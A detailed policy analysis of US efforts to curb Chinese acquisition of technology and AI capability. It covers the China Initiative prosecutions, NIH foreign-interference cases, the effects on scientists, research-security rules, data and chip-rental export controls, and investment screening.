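Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop what he described as a rapid rise in Chinese economic espionage. The initiative set priorities for prosecutors but did not change the law. The Department of Justice (2021) said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60 percent of its trade secret cases had some link to China. These percentages cover only the cases prosecutors chose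 to bring, so they partly reflect where investigators were looking. In January 2022, FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau had over 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025).

Far fewer cases reached a court. The Justice Department never defined what counted as part of the China Initiative, so MIT Technology Review built its own database, published in December 2021. It listed 77 cases against 148 people, about 88 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", which usually meant that a scientist had not told a funder about a post or money in China. Most of the rest involved hacking, smuggling or breaches of export rules.

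By the magazine's count, 16 of the initiative's 31 new cases in 2020 concerned research integrity. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) write in *Caught in the Crossfire* that the initiative mostly targeted academics, which the count supports for that year but not for the whole programme.

About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by the end of 2021. That is a low rate for federal prosecutors, but many of the defendants lived in China and never appeared in an American court. Prosecutors did better when they had evidence of theft. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain jet engine secrets from GE Aviation. He was later sentenced to 20 years in prison.

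Prosecutors did worse in their cases against academics, many of which ended in dismissal. In July 2021 they dropped charges against five Chinese researchers accused of hiding military ties on visa forms. Two months later a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee accused of hiding a Chinese post from NASA. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT, a year after arresting him. A jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts in April 2022, but the trial judge threw out three of them that September, and an appeals court reversed the last in July 2024.

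The best-known conviction was of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had lied about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan and had not declared income from a Chinese university. He was sentenced in 2023 to two days in prison, which he had already served, and six months of house arrest. In 2025 he became a full-time professor at Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen.

Rowe, a law professor who examined the academic cases, wrote before Tao's final appeal that almost all the professors had been convicted of some crime. But prosecutors had not charged any of them with economic espionage. The magazine's conviction rate differs from Rowe's mainly because the magazine counted every defendant, including hackers beyond the reach of American courts, while Rowe was writing about professors. Holden Thorp, who edits the journal *Science*, saw "very little, if any evidence" that trade secrets had reached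 China early (Thorp 2022, *The China Initiative must end*).

Not all critics wanted less enforcement. Emily Weinstein of CSET argued that prosecutors did harm by lumping cases like Lieber's together with espionage, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart*.

The Justice Department came to much the same conclusion. Matthew Olsen, who ran its National Security Division, ended the initiative on 23 February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that the cases had reflected genuine security concerns, but that grouping them under one country's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also worried that grant-fraud prosecutions were frightening scientists away. His division would now supervise academic cases. It would weigh the evidence of intent, the omission's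 importance to the funder, and the link to national or economic security before deciding whether a civil or administrative penalty was enough. Scientists who voluntarily corrected old forms would be less likely to face charges.

Prosecutors continued to bring theft cases after the China Initiative ended, and charged Linwei Ding two years later. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted to revive the programme under another name, but the Senate did not take up the bill.

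### The investigations at NIH

Most of the scientists investigated in this period never went to court. In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wrote to universities asking them to look into undisclosed foreign money. NIH then began sending universities the names of particular scientists.

NIH staff counted allegations against 721 scientists up to 12 June 2026 (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026, *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases*). NIH contacted the employer in 273 cases, and in 236 of those it found at least one serious violation, meaning an undisclosed grant, talent award, patent, shareholding or other financial interest. It found nothing wrong in ten. China was the country of concern in 243 cases. In all, 122 scientists resigned or were dismissed, and three were convicted of crimes.

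The results vary with who first raised the concern.

| Source of the concern | Cases | Undisclosed talent award | Resigned or dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH staff | 135 | 37% | 35% |
| The scientist's institution | 85 | 48% | 54% |
| FBI | 53 | 92% | 55% |

The FBI's leads were therefore good at finding people in talent programmes, and the 92 percent figure is evidence against critics who describe the whole exercise as a hunt for paperwork errors. But hiding a Chinese post is not the same as passing on somebody's results, and Valdez and colleagues have no category for theft. Such cases were also uncommon. HHS (2024), the department that includes NIH, testified to Congress that under 1 percent of its roughly 40,000 funded lead scientists were linked to any such concern.

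Most of the accused scientists identified as Asian. In *Research Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked NIH's cases for signs of discrimination. If NIH had pursued Asian scientists on thinner evidence, more of their cases should have ended without a serious violation, but GAO found no significant difference between races. This is reassuring about how NIH judged the cases it opened, but it does not show how many undisclosed ties to other countries nobody looked for. GAO could not run the same test at the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA or the National Science Foundation, because none of them had usable data.

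NIH eventually tried to repair relations. The article *Pandora's Box* quotes Monica Bertagnolli, then the NIH director, acknowledging that government actions had "unintended consequences" for Asian researchers, who might feel targeted.

### What happened to American science

The most careful study on the American side is Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*. They took 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had written at least one paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and compared them with 78,086 who had worked with other foreigners but not with anyone in China. Both groups were bound to lose citations over time, because newer papers have had fewer years to collect them. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts that common decline:

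$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

*T* is the logarithm of the average yearly citations of scientists with Chinese co-authors, and *C* is the same figure for the comparison group. The first bracket came to −0.96 and the second to −0.87. The difference, −0.09, means that citations of the scientists with Chinese co-authors fell about 9 percent relative to the comparison group. After adjustments for earlier output and ethnicity, the estimate was about 10 percent. The number of papers these scientists published barely changed.

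Jia and colleagues point out that the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic closed Chinese laboratories to visitors, and was wider in fields that depended more on NIH money. Both findings weigh against the pandemic as an explanation. The gap was no larger at universities with publicly known investigations than elsewhere, so fear seems to have spread well beyond the campuses where scientists lost their jobs. In 12 interviews, scientists described avoiding new projects in China, losing access to equipment and students there, and moving to topics they knew less well.

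Jia and colleagues say they cannot tell whether citations fell because the science got worse or because of a reluctance to cite it. Other evidence suggests that reluctance explains some of the drop. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found that the share of references in Chinese papers that went to American work fell by about 4 to 7 percent after 2016, compared with references to British work. For recent papers the fall was 10 to 12 percent. American scientists with friends in China probably relied on Chinese readers more than their colleagues did, so they would have lost citations even if their work was as good as before.

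Flynn and colleagues also compared scientists in America who had Chinese names with similar scientists who did not. After 2016, those with Chinese names published 2 to 6 percent less, and the rate at which they stopped publishing rose by 7 percent. New doctoral graduates with Chinese names became 4 percent less likely to stay in the country. These effects began before the China Initiative, so prosecutions cannot be the only cause. Flynn and colleagues attribute much of the change to the general hostility of those years.

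*Caught in the Crossfire* reports an online survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. It found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Engineers and computer scientists were among the most likely to say so.

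These figures are probably too high. The survey had no comparison group, and Xie and colleagues warn that the people most upset were the most likely to answer. It was run for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest. Thinking about leaving also doesn't necessarily mean that someone will leave. Xie and colleagues traced changes of address through 2.3 million papers and found that moves back to China had been rising steadily for years and sped up somewhat after 2018, but still involved very few people.

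Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher at UCLA, was one of those who did go, and he became head of an AI institute at Peking University. Xie and colleagues present him as an example of the losses the initiative caused, but the evidence they cite is an article on Chinese social media in which the writer thanked President Trump for sending him home.

### What happened to Chinese science

Chinese researchers' work suffered too, possibly more. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, compared Chinese scientists who had worked closely with Americans with others who had worked closely with Europeans. After 2018, relative to the Europeans' collaborators, the Americans' collaborators received 6 percent fewer citations and published about 9 percent fewer papers in leading journals. They found new co-authors, but weaker ones. The declines were largest for the best researchers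 and those in fields dominated by Americans. An earlier version, *Does Chinese research hinge on US co-authors?* (2023), also found a shift towards more basic research.

Extending this result to the whole country requires some bold assumptions. Aghion and colleagues estimate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in leading journals in 2021 instead of 60,000, a loss of one in six. The calculation assumes that each missing American collaborator was essential to a paper, which fits their data. It also attributes the entire fall in joint work after 2018 to American policy, although the pandemic had closed the borders by 2021. A similar study by Li and Wang found a much smaller effect on each researcher. Even on the higher estimate, China's total output fell by only 4 percent and its best work kept trending upward, so Aghion and colleagues describe the national effect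 as relatively modest.

Flynn and colleagues found no loss among Chinese scientists who had mainly cited American papers, compared with those who had mainly cited British ones. The two studies' findings are compatible because they measured different things. Chinese scientists could still read American papers, but those who had worked with an American lost a colleague. If this explains the different results, it supports the Corson report's distinction between published results and skill that people pick up by working together.

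Jia and colleagues also looked at whole fields. In those where their estimated loss for American scientists was ten points larger, American output had grown about 3 percent more slowly and Chinese output about 5 percent more slowly, relative to 48 other countries. This is only a correlation, but together with the work of Aghion and colleagues, who expect larger losses on the Chinese side, it gives supporters of restriction a better argument than most of them use. If only relative position matters, a policy that sets China back more than America has done some good.

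That argument is harder to make for AI. Jia and colleagues studied life scientists, and the other studies mostly combine many sciences. AlShebli, Rahwan and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers have more impact than papers from either country alone, though better researchers may simply be more likely to collaborate. But most of DeepSeek's authors had only ever worked at Chinese institutions, and a Chinese AI company with few American co-authors has little to lose when joint projects end.

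These studies count papers, citations, and researchers' moves and fears. None measures theft or theft prevented, so if somebody was too afraid to copy a trade secret from an American laboratory, that would not show up in any of them.

### The rules that replaced trials

By the time the China Initiative ended, the government already had a way to enforce disclosure that took less effort than prosecution. In January 2021, days before leaving office, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33). It requires funding agencies to collect the same kinds of information from every grant applicant, including foreign posts, other sources of money and membership of foreign talent programmes, and to keep collecting it for as long as the grant lasts. A researcher who leaves something out can lose the grant or, in serious cases, be barred from federal funding.

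The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added requirements beyond disclosure. Researchers with federal grants must now certify that they are not in a "malign" talent programme. According to GAO, a programme is malign if it pays someone to do things such as transfer intellectual property without authorization, and if its sponsor is an institution in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or one on certain American lists. An ordinary job offer or conference invitation does not meet that test. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must also run a security programme that covers computer systems, foreign travel, training and export rules.

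University officials told GAO that standard forms have made disclosure clearer and less work. The Defense Department, Energy Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation had adopted the forms by August 2025, and NIH planned to by January 2026. But two of the five agencies still had no final written procedure for handling violations, nearly five years after GAO first recommended one. NASA had closed the office responsible for these reviews in April 2025 and could not say when its policy for reducing risks would be ready. The National Science Foundation was still deciding cases as they came up.

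Republicans on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party think disclosure is not nearly enough. In September 2024 the committee reported about 8,800 papers that acknowledged Defense Department funding and had a co-author at a Chinese institution. More than 2,000 of them had co-authors tied to China's defence research and industry. In September 2025 the committee reported finding about 1,400 such papers in two years, and in December 2025 it reported about 4,300 connected to the Energy Department, roughly half with partners linked to the Chinese military. Georgia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley gave up joint institutes in China around the time of the first report.

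The counts show that existing rules allow a great deal of joint work with institutions that also serve the Chinese army. They are weaker evidence of how much that work helps the army, because the papers are public and dozens of mainly civilian Chinese universities have some formal tie to the defence industry. A paper acknowledging American funding doesn't mean that the money paid for the Chinese share of the project. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed denying federal money to researchers who collaborate with such institutions. The House passed the measure as part of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version in December 2025 after scientists objected that it was too broad.

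Some U.S. states have gone further than the federal government. A Florida law that took effect in July 2023 requires public universities to get state approval before making agreements with institutions or people from any of seven countries, including China. Universities interpreted this to include hiring Chinese graduate students as research assistants. Two students and a professor sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge blocked that use of the law while the case continued. In November 2024 the governor of Texas barred state employees, including public university staff, from travelling to China for work.

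Since May 2024, Canada's federal funders have refused grants in sensitive fields, including AI, if anyone on the research team is affiliated with or receives support from an institution on a published list. The first list had 103 institutions, 85 in China, 12 in Iran and 6 in Russia. Researchers can check the list before applying and can end an affiliation to become eligible. The rule applies regardless of nationality and does not forbid privately funded work with the same institutions. Its weakness is that an unlisted institution can pass results to a listed one.

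The European Union has no such list. In May 2024 its member states agreed to recommend that governments, funders and universities judge the risks of each partnership by the country, the partner and the subject. The recommendation names no country and is not binding, so its effect depends on each government. The EU is stricter with its own funding, and since 2023 it has excluded Chinese organisations from the Horizon Europe projects closest to market. Australia's foreign minister has been able since 2020 to cancel agreements between public universities and foreign governments.

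All of these rules work through public grants or public universities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not need federal research grants to train models, and their engineers may never fill in such a disclosure form. Research security rules therefore mostly affect early university research, which is usually meant for publication anyway, and have very little effect on the training recipes that a Chinese developer would most want.

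### Whether deterrence worked

Supporters of enforcement can reply that the studies count only losses. A researcher who turns down a secret contract with a Chinese university leaves no record of what they would have passed on. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), published by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, describes hacking, insider theft and transfers disguised as collaboration as parts of a single Chinese effort, and calls for the US government to do more to disrupt it. Zhu's career shows why a supporter might doubt that the researchers who left were a pure loss. Newsweek reported in 2023 that his work had received at least $30 million in American federal grants, and that while at UCLA he had set up a parallel institute near Wuhan and joined a Chinese talent programme.

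Some of the deterrent effect is visible. Xie and colleagues cite a sharp fall by 2021 in the number of scientists who listed both an American and a Chinese institution on their papers. Investigators had worried about these double posts. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports that joint work between the two countries in important technologies peaked in 2019, and presents this as a sign that the policies are working. NIH contacted institutions about 158 scientists in 2018 and 2019 but only 115 in the six and a half years since.

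So the policies changed behaviour, but the figures would look much the same whether researchers had given up dangerous arrangements, given up harmless ones, or learned to hide their arrangements better. Collaboration with countries that nobody was investigating also fell, or at least stopped growing. *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health* found that the share of NIH-funded papers with any foreign co-author peaked at 34.1 percent in 2018 and was 31.9 percent in 2023.

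An agency could get a better answer by checking a random sample of its grant holders every few years and publishing how many had undisclosed ties. This would show whether a drop in cases meant that fewer people were concealing ties or that investigators were looking less. It would not measure how many secrets were stolen.

The defenders' claim about cost is easier to check. The government recovered money or agreed on repayment in 55 NIH cases. The 49 that needed no action by the Justice Department brought in about $22 million, compared with about $18 million from the other six. Disclosure also lets honest researchers fix a mistake before it becomes a crime, a chance that prosecution did not give Gang Chen.

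Administrative inquiries are easier to carry out than prosecutions, but they have victims too. A defendant in a criminal trial has a lawyer, sees the evidence and can appeal, as Tao successfully did. A scientist whom NIH names to a university usually has to rely on that university for a defence, and the university may care more about its next grant. One person told GAO that the accused often do not learn enough to answer the charge. Far more scientists lost their jobs this way than were convicted, and without appeals court records, outsiders cannot tell how many deserved to.

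## Data, rented computing and business partnerships

Rules on grants and universities have little effect on a company that can pay for what it needs. A Chinese AI developer can buy datasets, rent chips in another country or go into business with a foreign firm. For a long time most of this was legal, and the US government has tried to restrict much of it only in the past few years.

### Buying data, and losing it through suppliers

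Data brokers collect records about people from phone apps, shops and public files, and sell them in bulk. These records are of little use for training language models, but they can train software that predicts disease, recognises faces or follows people's movements. In April 2025 a Justice Department rule barred American companies from selling large amounts of sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to firms and people tied to them. The limit is 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 for face scans and other biometric identifiers, and 10,000 for health or financial records. The rule applies even if names are removed. Contracts with buyers in other foreign countries must forbid reselling the data to any of the six.

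The rule has probably raised the price of brokered data without cutting off Chinese buyers. A Chinese buyer now needs a front company or a dishonest reseller, and an American broker has little way of knowing whether a customer in a third country keeps its promise not to resell the data to China. No public figures show how many sales the rule has stopped. The rule also protects privacy better than it protects AI research. It doesn't cover a collection of difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions, because the collection contains no personal data, but a language model developer would much rather have that than a list of phone locations.

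NIH went further with its own databases, and also in April 2025 it stopped institutions in the same six countries from using its controlled-access collections, which hold genetic and medical records that scientists must apply to see. Cancer researchers in China lost access to SEER, a large register of American cancer cases. The ban depends on where the institution is, so a Chinese scientist at an American university can still apply. The ban blocks new requests from these institutions, but it can't recover data already downloaded, and other countries have similar collections. The Guardian reported the same month that about one in five successful applications to use UK Biobank, which has health data on half a million volunteers, came from China.

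Language model developers get the data they value most from contractors. Mercor, an American start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write tasks for AI models and judge the answers. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). In March 2026 hackers put malicious code into an update of LiteLLM, a free tool that programmers use to connect their software to AI models. Mercor was one of thousands of firms affected, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), and the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility for the breach.

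Besides personal information, the hackers may have obtained details of how Mercor's customers train their models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. A contractor's files can include the instructions it gives its specialists and the guides they use to mark answers. A rival could use these to learn which skills a laboratory thinks its model lacks and what it counts as a good answer, and could also reuse the tasks. One contractor may hold such files for several competing laboratories, so a breach there could expose them however well they protect their own computers. Nobody has shown publicly that a state obtained Mercor's files, but hackers who steal for money may sell to any buyer, including a state.

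The only known penalty was that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. But Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 percent of it came from companies that build AI models. By July it was in talks with investors at a valuation of $20 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. A supplier that can lose a customer as large as Meta and still double its valuation has only a modest financial reason to spend more on security. Its remaining customers could demand better protection in their contracts, but they don't publish the terms.

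Some Chinese developers also buy resellers' logs of other people's conversations with American models, and none of these data rules was written to stop that trade.

### Training on chips in another country

A Chinese company can train a model on chips that never enter China by renting them from a data centre abroad. It uploads its data and code, then downloads the finished weights. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. They carried the data because sending so much over the internet would have been slow and might have attracted attention. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to take the trained model home.

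The newspaper later reported a larger deal in Indonesia, which Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* summarises. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained the use of about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from sale to China. The contract was worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator owned the chips but bought them only after finding its Chinese customer, so it in effect ordered them for INF Tech.

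American export law was written for things that cross a border. Someone who rents a chip receives only the results of their own calculations, not the chip, its design or the software that controls it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had advised that selling computing capacity was not covered, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice, which cloud companies had relied on for many years.

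In October 2023, BIS tried to stop exports of advanced chips to third countries when the chips were "for" a company headquartered in China. But it did not say whether a data centre that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese company was buying them "for" that company. Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this mainly to data centres built to sell computing to China. Some of the chips may have been smuggled onward, but Chinese companies had little need to smuggle chips because they could apparently rent them legally.

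### What a training run costs to rent

A rough estimate of the rent starts with the number of chip-hours a run needs:

$$\text{chip-hours} = \frac{C}{3600 \times u \times F}$$

*C* is the number of operations in the training run, *F* is the number a chip can do each second at full speed, and *u* is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Nvidia's H100, a common chip from the generation before Blackwell, can do about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second at the precision normally used in training. The table is based on the assumption that an H100 reaches 40 percent of this speed and rents for $2.50 an hour.

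| | A run the size of DeepSeek's V3 | A much larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| H100 hours | 2.3 million | 70 million |
| Rent | $5.8 million | $175 million |
| Time on INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips | 18 days | 18 months |

The result for the smaller run is close to DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million, which is based on more chip-hours at a lower rent of $2 an hour. Even with the cost of earlier experiments included, a well-funded start-up could afford to rent enough chips for a model like V3. The larger run is harder because it would take 18 months on INF Tech's cluster. To finish in 100 days, a company would need about 29,000 H100s in one place, and few operators could rent out that many without anyone noticing.

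### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS introduced a rule targeting rented computing. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if they know it gives customers from China and other countries under an American arms embargo more than a set amount of computing in total. A data centre that refuses to say who its customers are is presumed to be over the limit unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule exempts data centres that provide these customers with computing only for systems that recommend products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. That probably suits companies such as ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations.

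BIS set the limit at 12 million points of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. According to National Law Review, exceeding it takes 758 H100s or 334 Blackwell B200s. INF Tech's cluster would be at almost seven times the limit.

At the same 40 percent efficiency, a cluster just under the limit could train a model the size of V3 in about four months. The larger run would take more than ten years. The rule therefore allows training at the scale of the model DeepSeek released in late 2024, but obstructs much larger runs. A developer could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. This would work for separate experiments or for running a finished model for customers, but not for one large training run, because its chips must constantly exchange results. Linking the sites wouldn't help, because the rule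 counts data centres that work together as one.

The rule's oddest gap is in the United States. Chips that stay in an American data centre have never been exported, so National Law Review concludes that the rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents them there. The authorities could question American operators more easily than a company in Jakarta, but the rule doesn't require those operators to check their customers.

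Lawyers also doubt that BIS has the authority for all of this. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already covered data centres where Chinese companies used more than half of the computing, and that violators should report themselves. This seems inconsistent with its earlier advice and with what Congress understood the law to be. In December 2025 Senator Dave McCormick's office (2025) quoted him as saying that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when someone trained a model on American chips remotely. BIS (2026) said the new rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. A court could find that BIS may restrict the sale of chips to a data centre but may not require a licence to rent computing there.

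The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of that question by adding remote access to the activities BIS can license and punish. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it had not passed the Senate by mid-November. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a Washington policy institute, supports the bill but says the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. Congress may instead restrict remote access through the AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms and would bar sales to China of chips as good as Blackwell for at least 18 months. Both houses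 still had to pass the defence bill.

American policy on direct sales has repeatedly changed direction. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for some advanced chips bound for China. It required the Chinese buyers to screen their remote users so that they could not rent the chips to prohibited buyers (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia later said it had stopped selling the H200, the best chip it could ship under these licences.

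Nvidia has also begun to refuse customers who rent more than half of their graphics chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, which relays a CNBC report. A large operator with 10,000 H100s could stay within that limit while renting Chinese companies more than six times what the new rule allows without a licence.

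Controls on shipping thus moved the computing to Southeast Asia, but Chinese companies could still use it. The November rule will probably raise the price of large clusters, since an operator must now get a licence, hide its customers or give up future supplies. The rule may also move the trade again. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports an American allegation that Moonshot used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, and adds that the company sought access in Europe. The new country-based licences cover Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but no European country. However, the limit on renting applies everywhere outside the United States.

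Smuggling is the illegal alternative, and its scale is uncertain. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and in March 2026 it charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers through a company in Southeast Asia. The department is also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025 (Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Singapore suspects that servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere, and Malaysia is checking whether a Megaspeed subsidiary broke its permit rule of July 2025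 (The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that the company had found no evidence of diversion, though he admitted that it had blacklisted Megaspeed for suspicious activity (Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold more than 7,000 chips if each had the usual eight. Prosecutions on this scale raise the price of smuggled chips but, judging by the CNAS estimate, catch only part of the trade.

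### Laboratories on both sides

Foreign companies have also trained Chinese researchers in China. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 four researchers there published the residual network, a design that made very deep networks much easier to train. Transformers still use the idea. One of the four, Zhang Xiangyu, is now chief scientist of StepFun, a Chinese developer that the American agencies accuse of distillation. Microsoft also gained a lot from the laboratory, including the residual network and years of work from people it might not have been able to hire in Seattle.

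Export rules limit the controlled technology that a company can send to its laboratory in China, but they don't forbid it from running one. Microsoft set tighter limits of its own. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that the company had excluded its Beijing researchers from the small group with early access to GPT-4 and had restricted their work on subjects such as facial recognition. IBM closed its Chinese research and development operation in 2024, which affected more than 1,000 employees, and Amazon closed its AI laboratory in Shanghai in 2025.

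When an American company closes a laboratory in China, the staff stop learning its newer methods, but experienced people also enter the Chinese job market. Like researchers refused visas, they may well join a Chinese company such as ByteDance. Microsoft partly addressed this problem in 2024 by asking several hundred of its cloud and AI staff in China to consider moving to other countries, including the United States and Ireland, where they would keep working for Microsoft.

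Chinese companies also have laboratories in the United States, which lets them hire people who wouldn't move to Beijing. Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley, which Andrew Ng helped build from 2014, employed Dario Amodei before he went to Google and later co-founded Anthropic. The laboratory's staff published much of their work, so other companies learned from it.

### Joint ventures and investment

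A joint venture can give a foreign company both a design and help from the people who made it. In 2016 the American chip maker AMD agreed to license processor designs to ventures with a Chinese partner for $293 million plus royalties. Hygon, the Chinese company in the partnership, adapted the designs for its own processors. AMD said it had briefed the American authorities beforehand and met no objection. In June 2019 the Commerce Department put Hygon and several related firms on the Entity List, and AMD stopped supplying new technology. Hygon kept making chips from the designs it already had, and now also sells AI chips.

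Governments have had more success when they act before a deal is complete. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and the president can block them. In 2017 President Trump stopped a Chinese-backed fund from buying Lattice Semiconductor for $1.3 billion. A 2018 law extended these reviews to small stakes in sensitive businesses if the investor gets a board seat or access to nonpublic technical information. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, found that Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from about $46 billion in 2016 to $5 billion in 2018. Beijing's own limits on sending money abroad explain part of the drop, which began before the 2018 law.

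Britain applies a similar law to licences as well as company purchases. In July 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision sensor to a Beijing company. The sensor processes images on the chip that captures them, and ministers judged that the technology could have military uses. Such screening has largely stopped openly Chinese buyers from acquiring sensitive companies and patents. It works less well against a small stake held through an investment fund in another country, because the agencies first have to find out whose money it is.

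The United States also restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. Besides money, venture investors give young companies advice, help with hiring and introductions to other firms. Since January 2025 a Treasury rule has forbidden Americans to invest in Chinese companies that develop AI for military or surveillance purposes, or that train any model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. For models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, they only have to notify the Treasury. DeepSeek's V3, at 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, would require only notification, so an American could still have bought a stake in a company whose largest model was as capable as V3. Congress put the programme into law in December 2025.

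The rule exempts publicly traded shares. When MiniMax and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, they could sell shares to investors whose venture funds might have been barred from backing them. Public shareholders rarely help a company hire engineers, so the exemption lets in money without most of the advice that venture investors give. Chinese developers can also raise money from Alibaba, Tencent and state funds. The rule has therefore probably deprived the leading laboratories of some contacts abroad but very little capital.

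Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that builds AI agents, shows how a company can relocate to avoid questions about whether the rule covers it. The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus in April 2025, and the Treasury reportedly asked about the deal. Manus didn't train its own large model, so there was a case that the rule didn't apply. Within months it had moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China. Beijing still had power over the company after the move, and ordered Meta's purchase of it to be undone.

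## Export controls on the models themselves

Controls on chips and investment limit the resources a rival can use to build models. The US government has also tried twice to control finished models. In January 2025 it issued a rule on model weights, which BIS never enforced. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, which led the company to switch both off for everyone.

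### When using a model counts as exporting it

Export rules cover goods, software and technical information, so they fit model weights quite well. A company that sends unpublished weights to a customer abroad has exported technology. If an engineer on a work visa opens the same file in San Francisco, that is probably a deemed export. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology, the recipient and the intended use.

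It is much less clear that a company exports anything when it answers a prompt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the customer never sees the weights, the design or the source code. For a deemed export to occur, the company must "release" technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of prompts and answers as a release.

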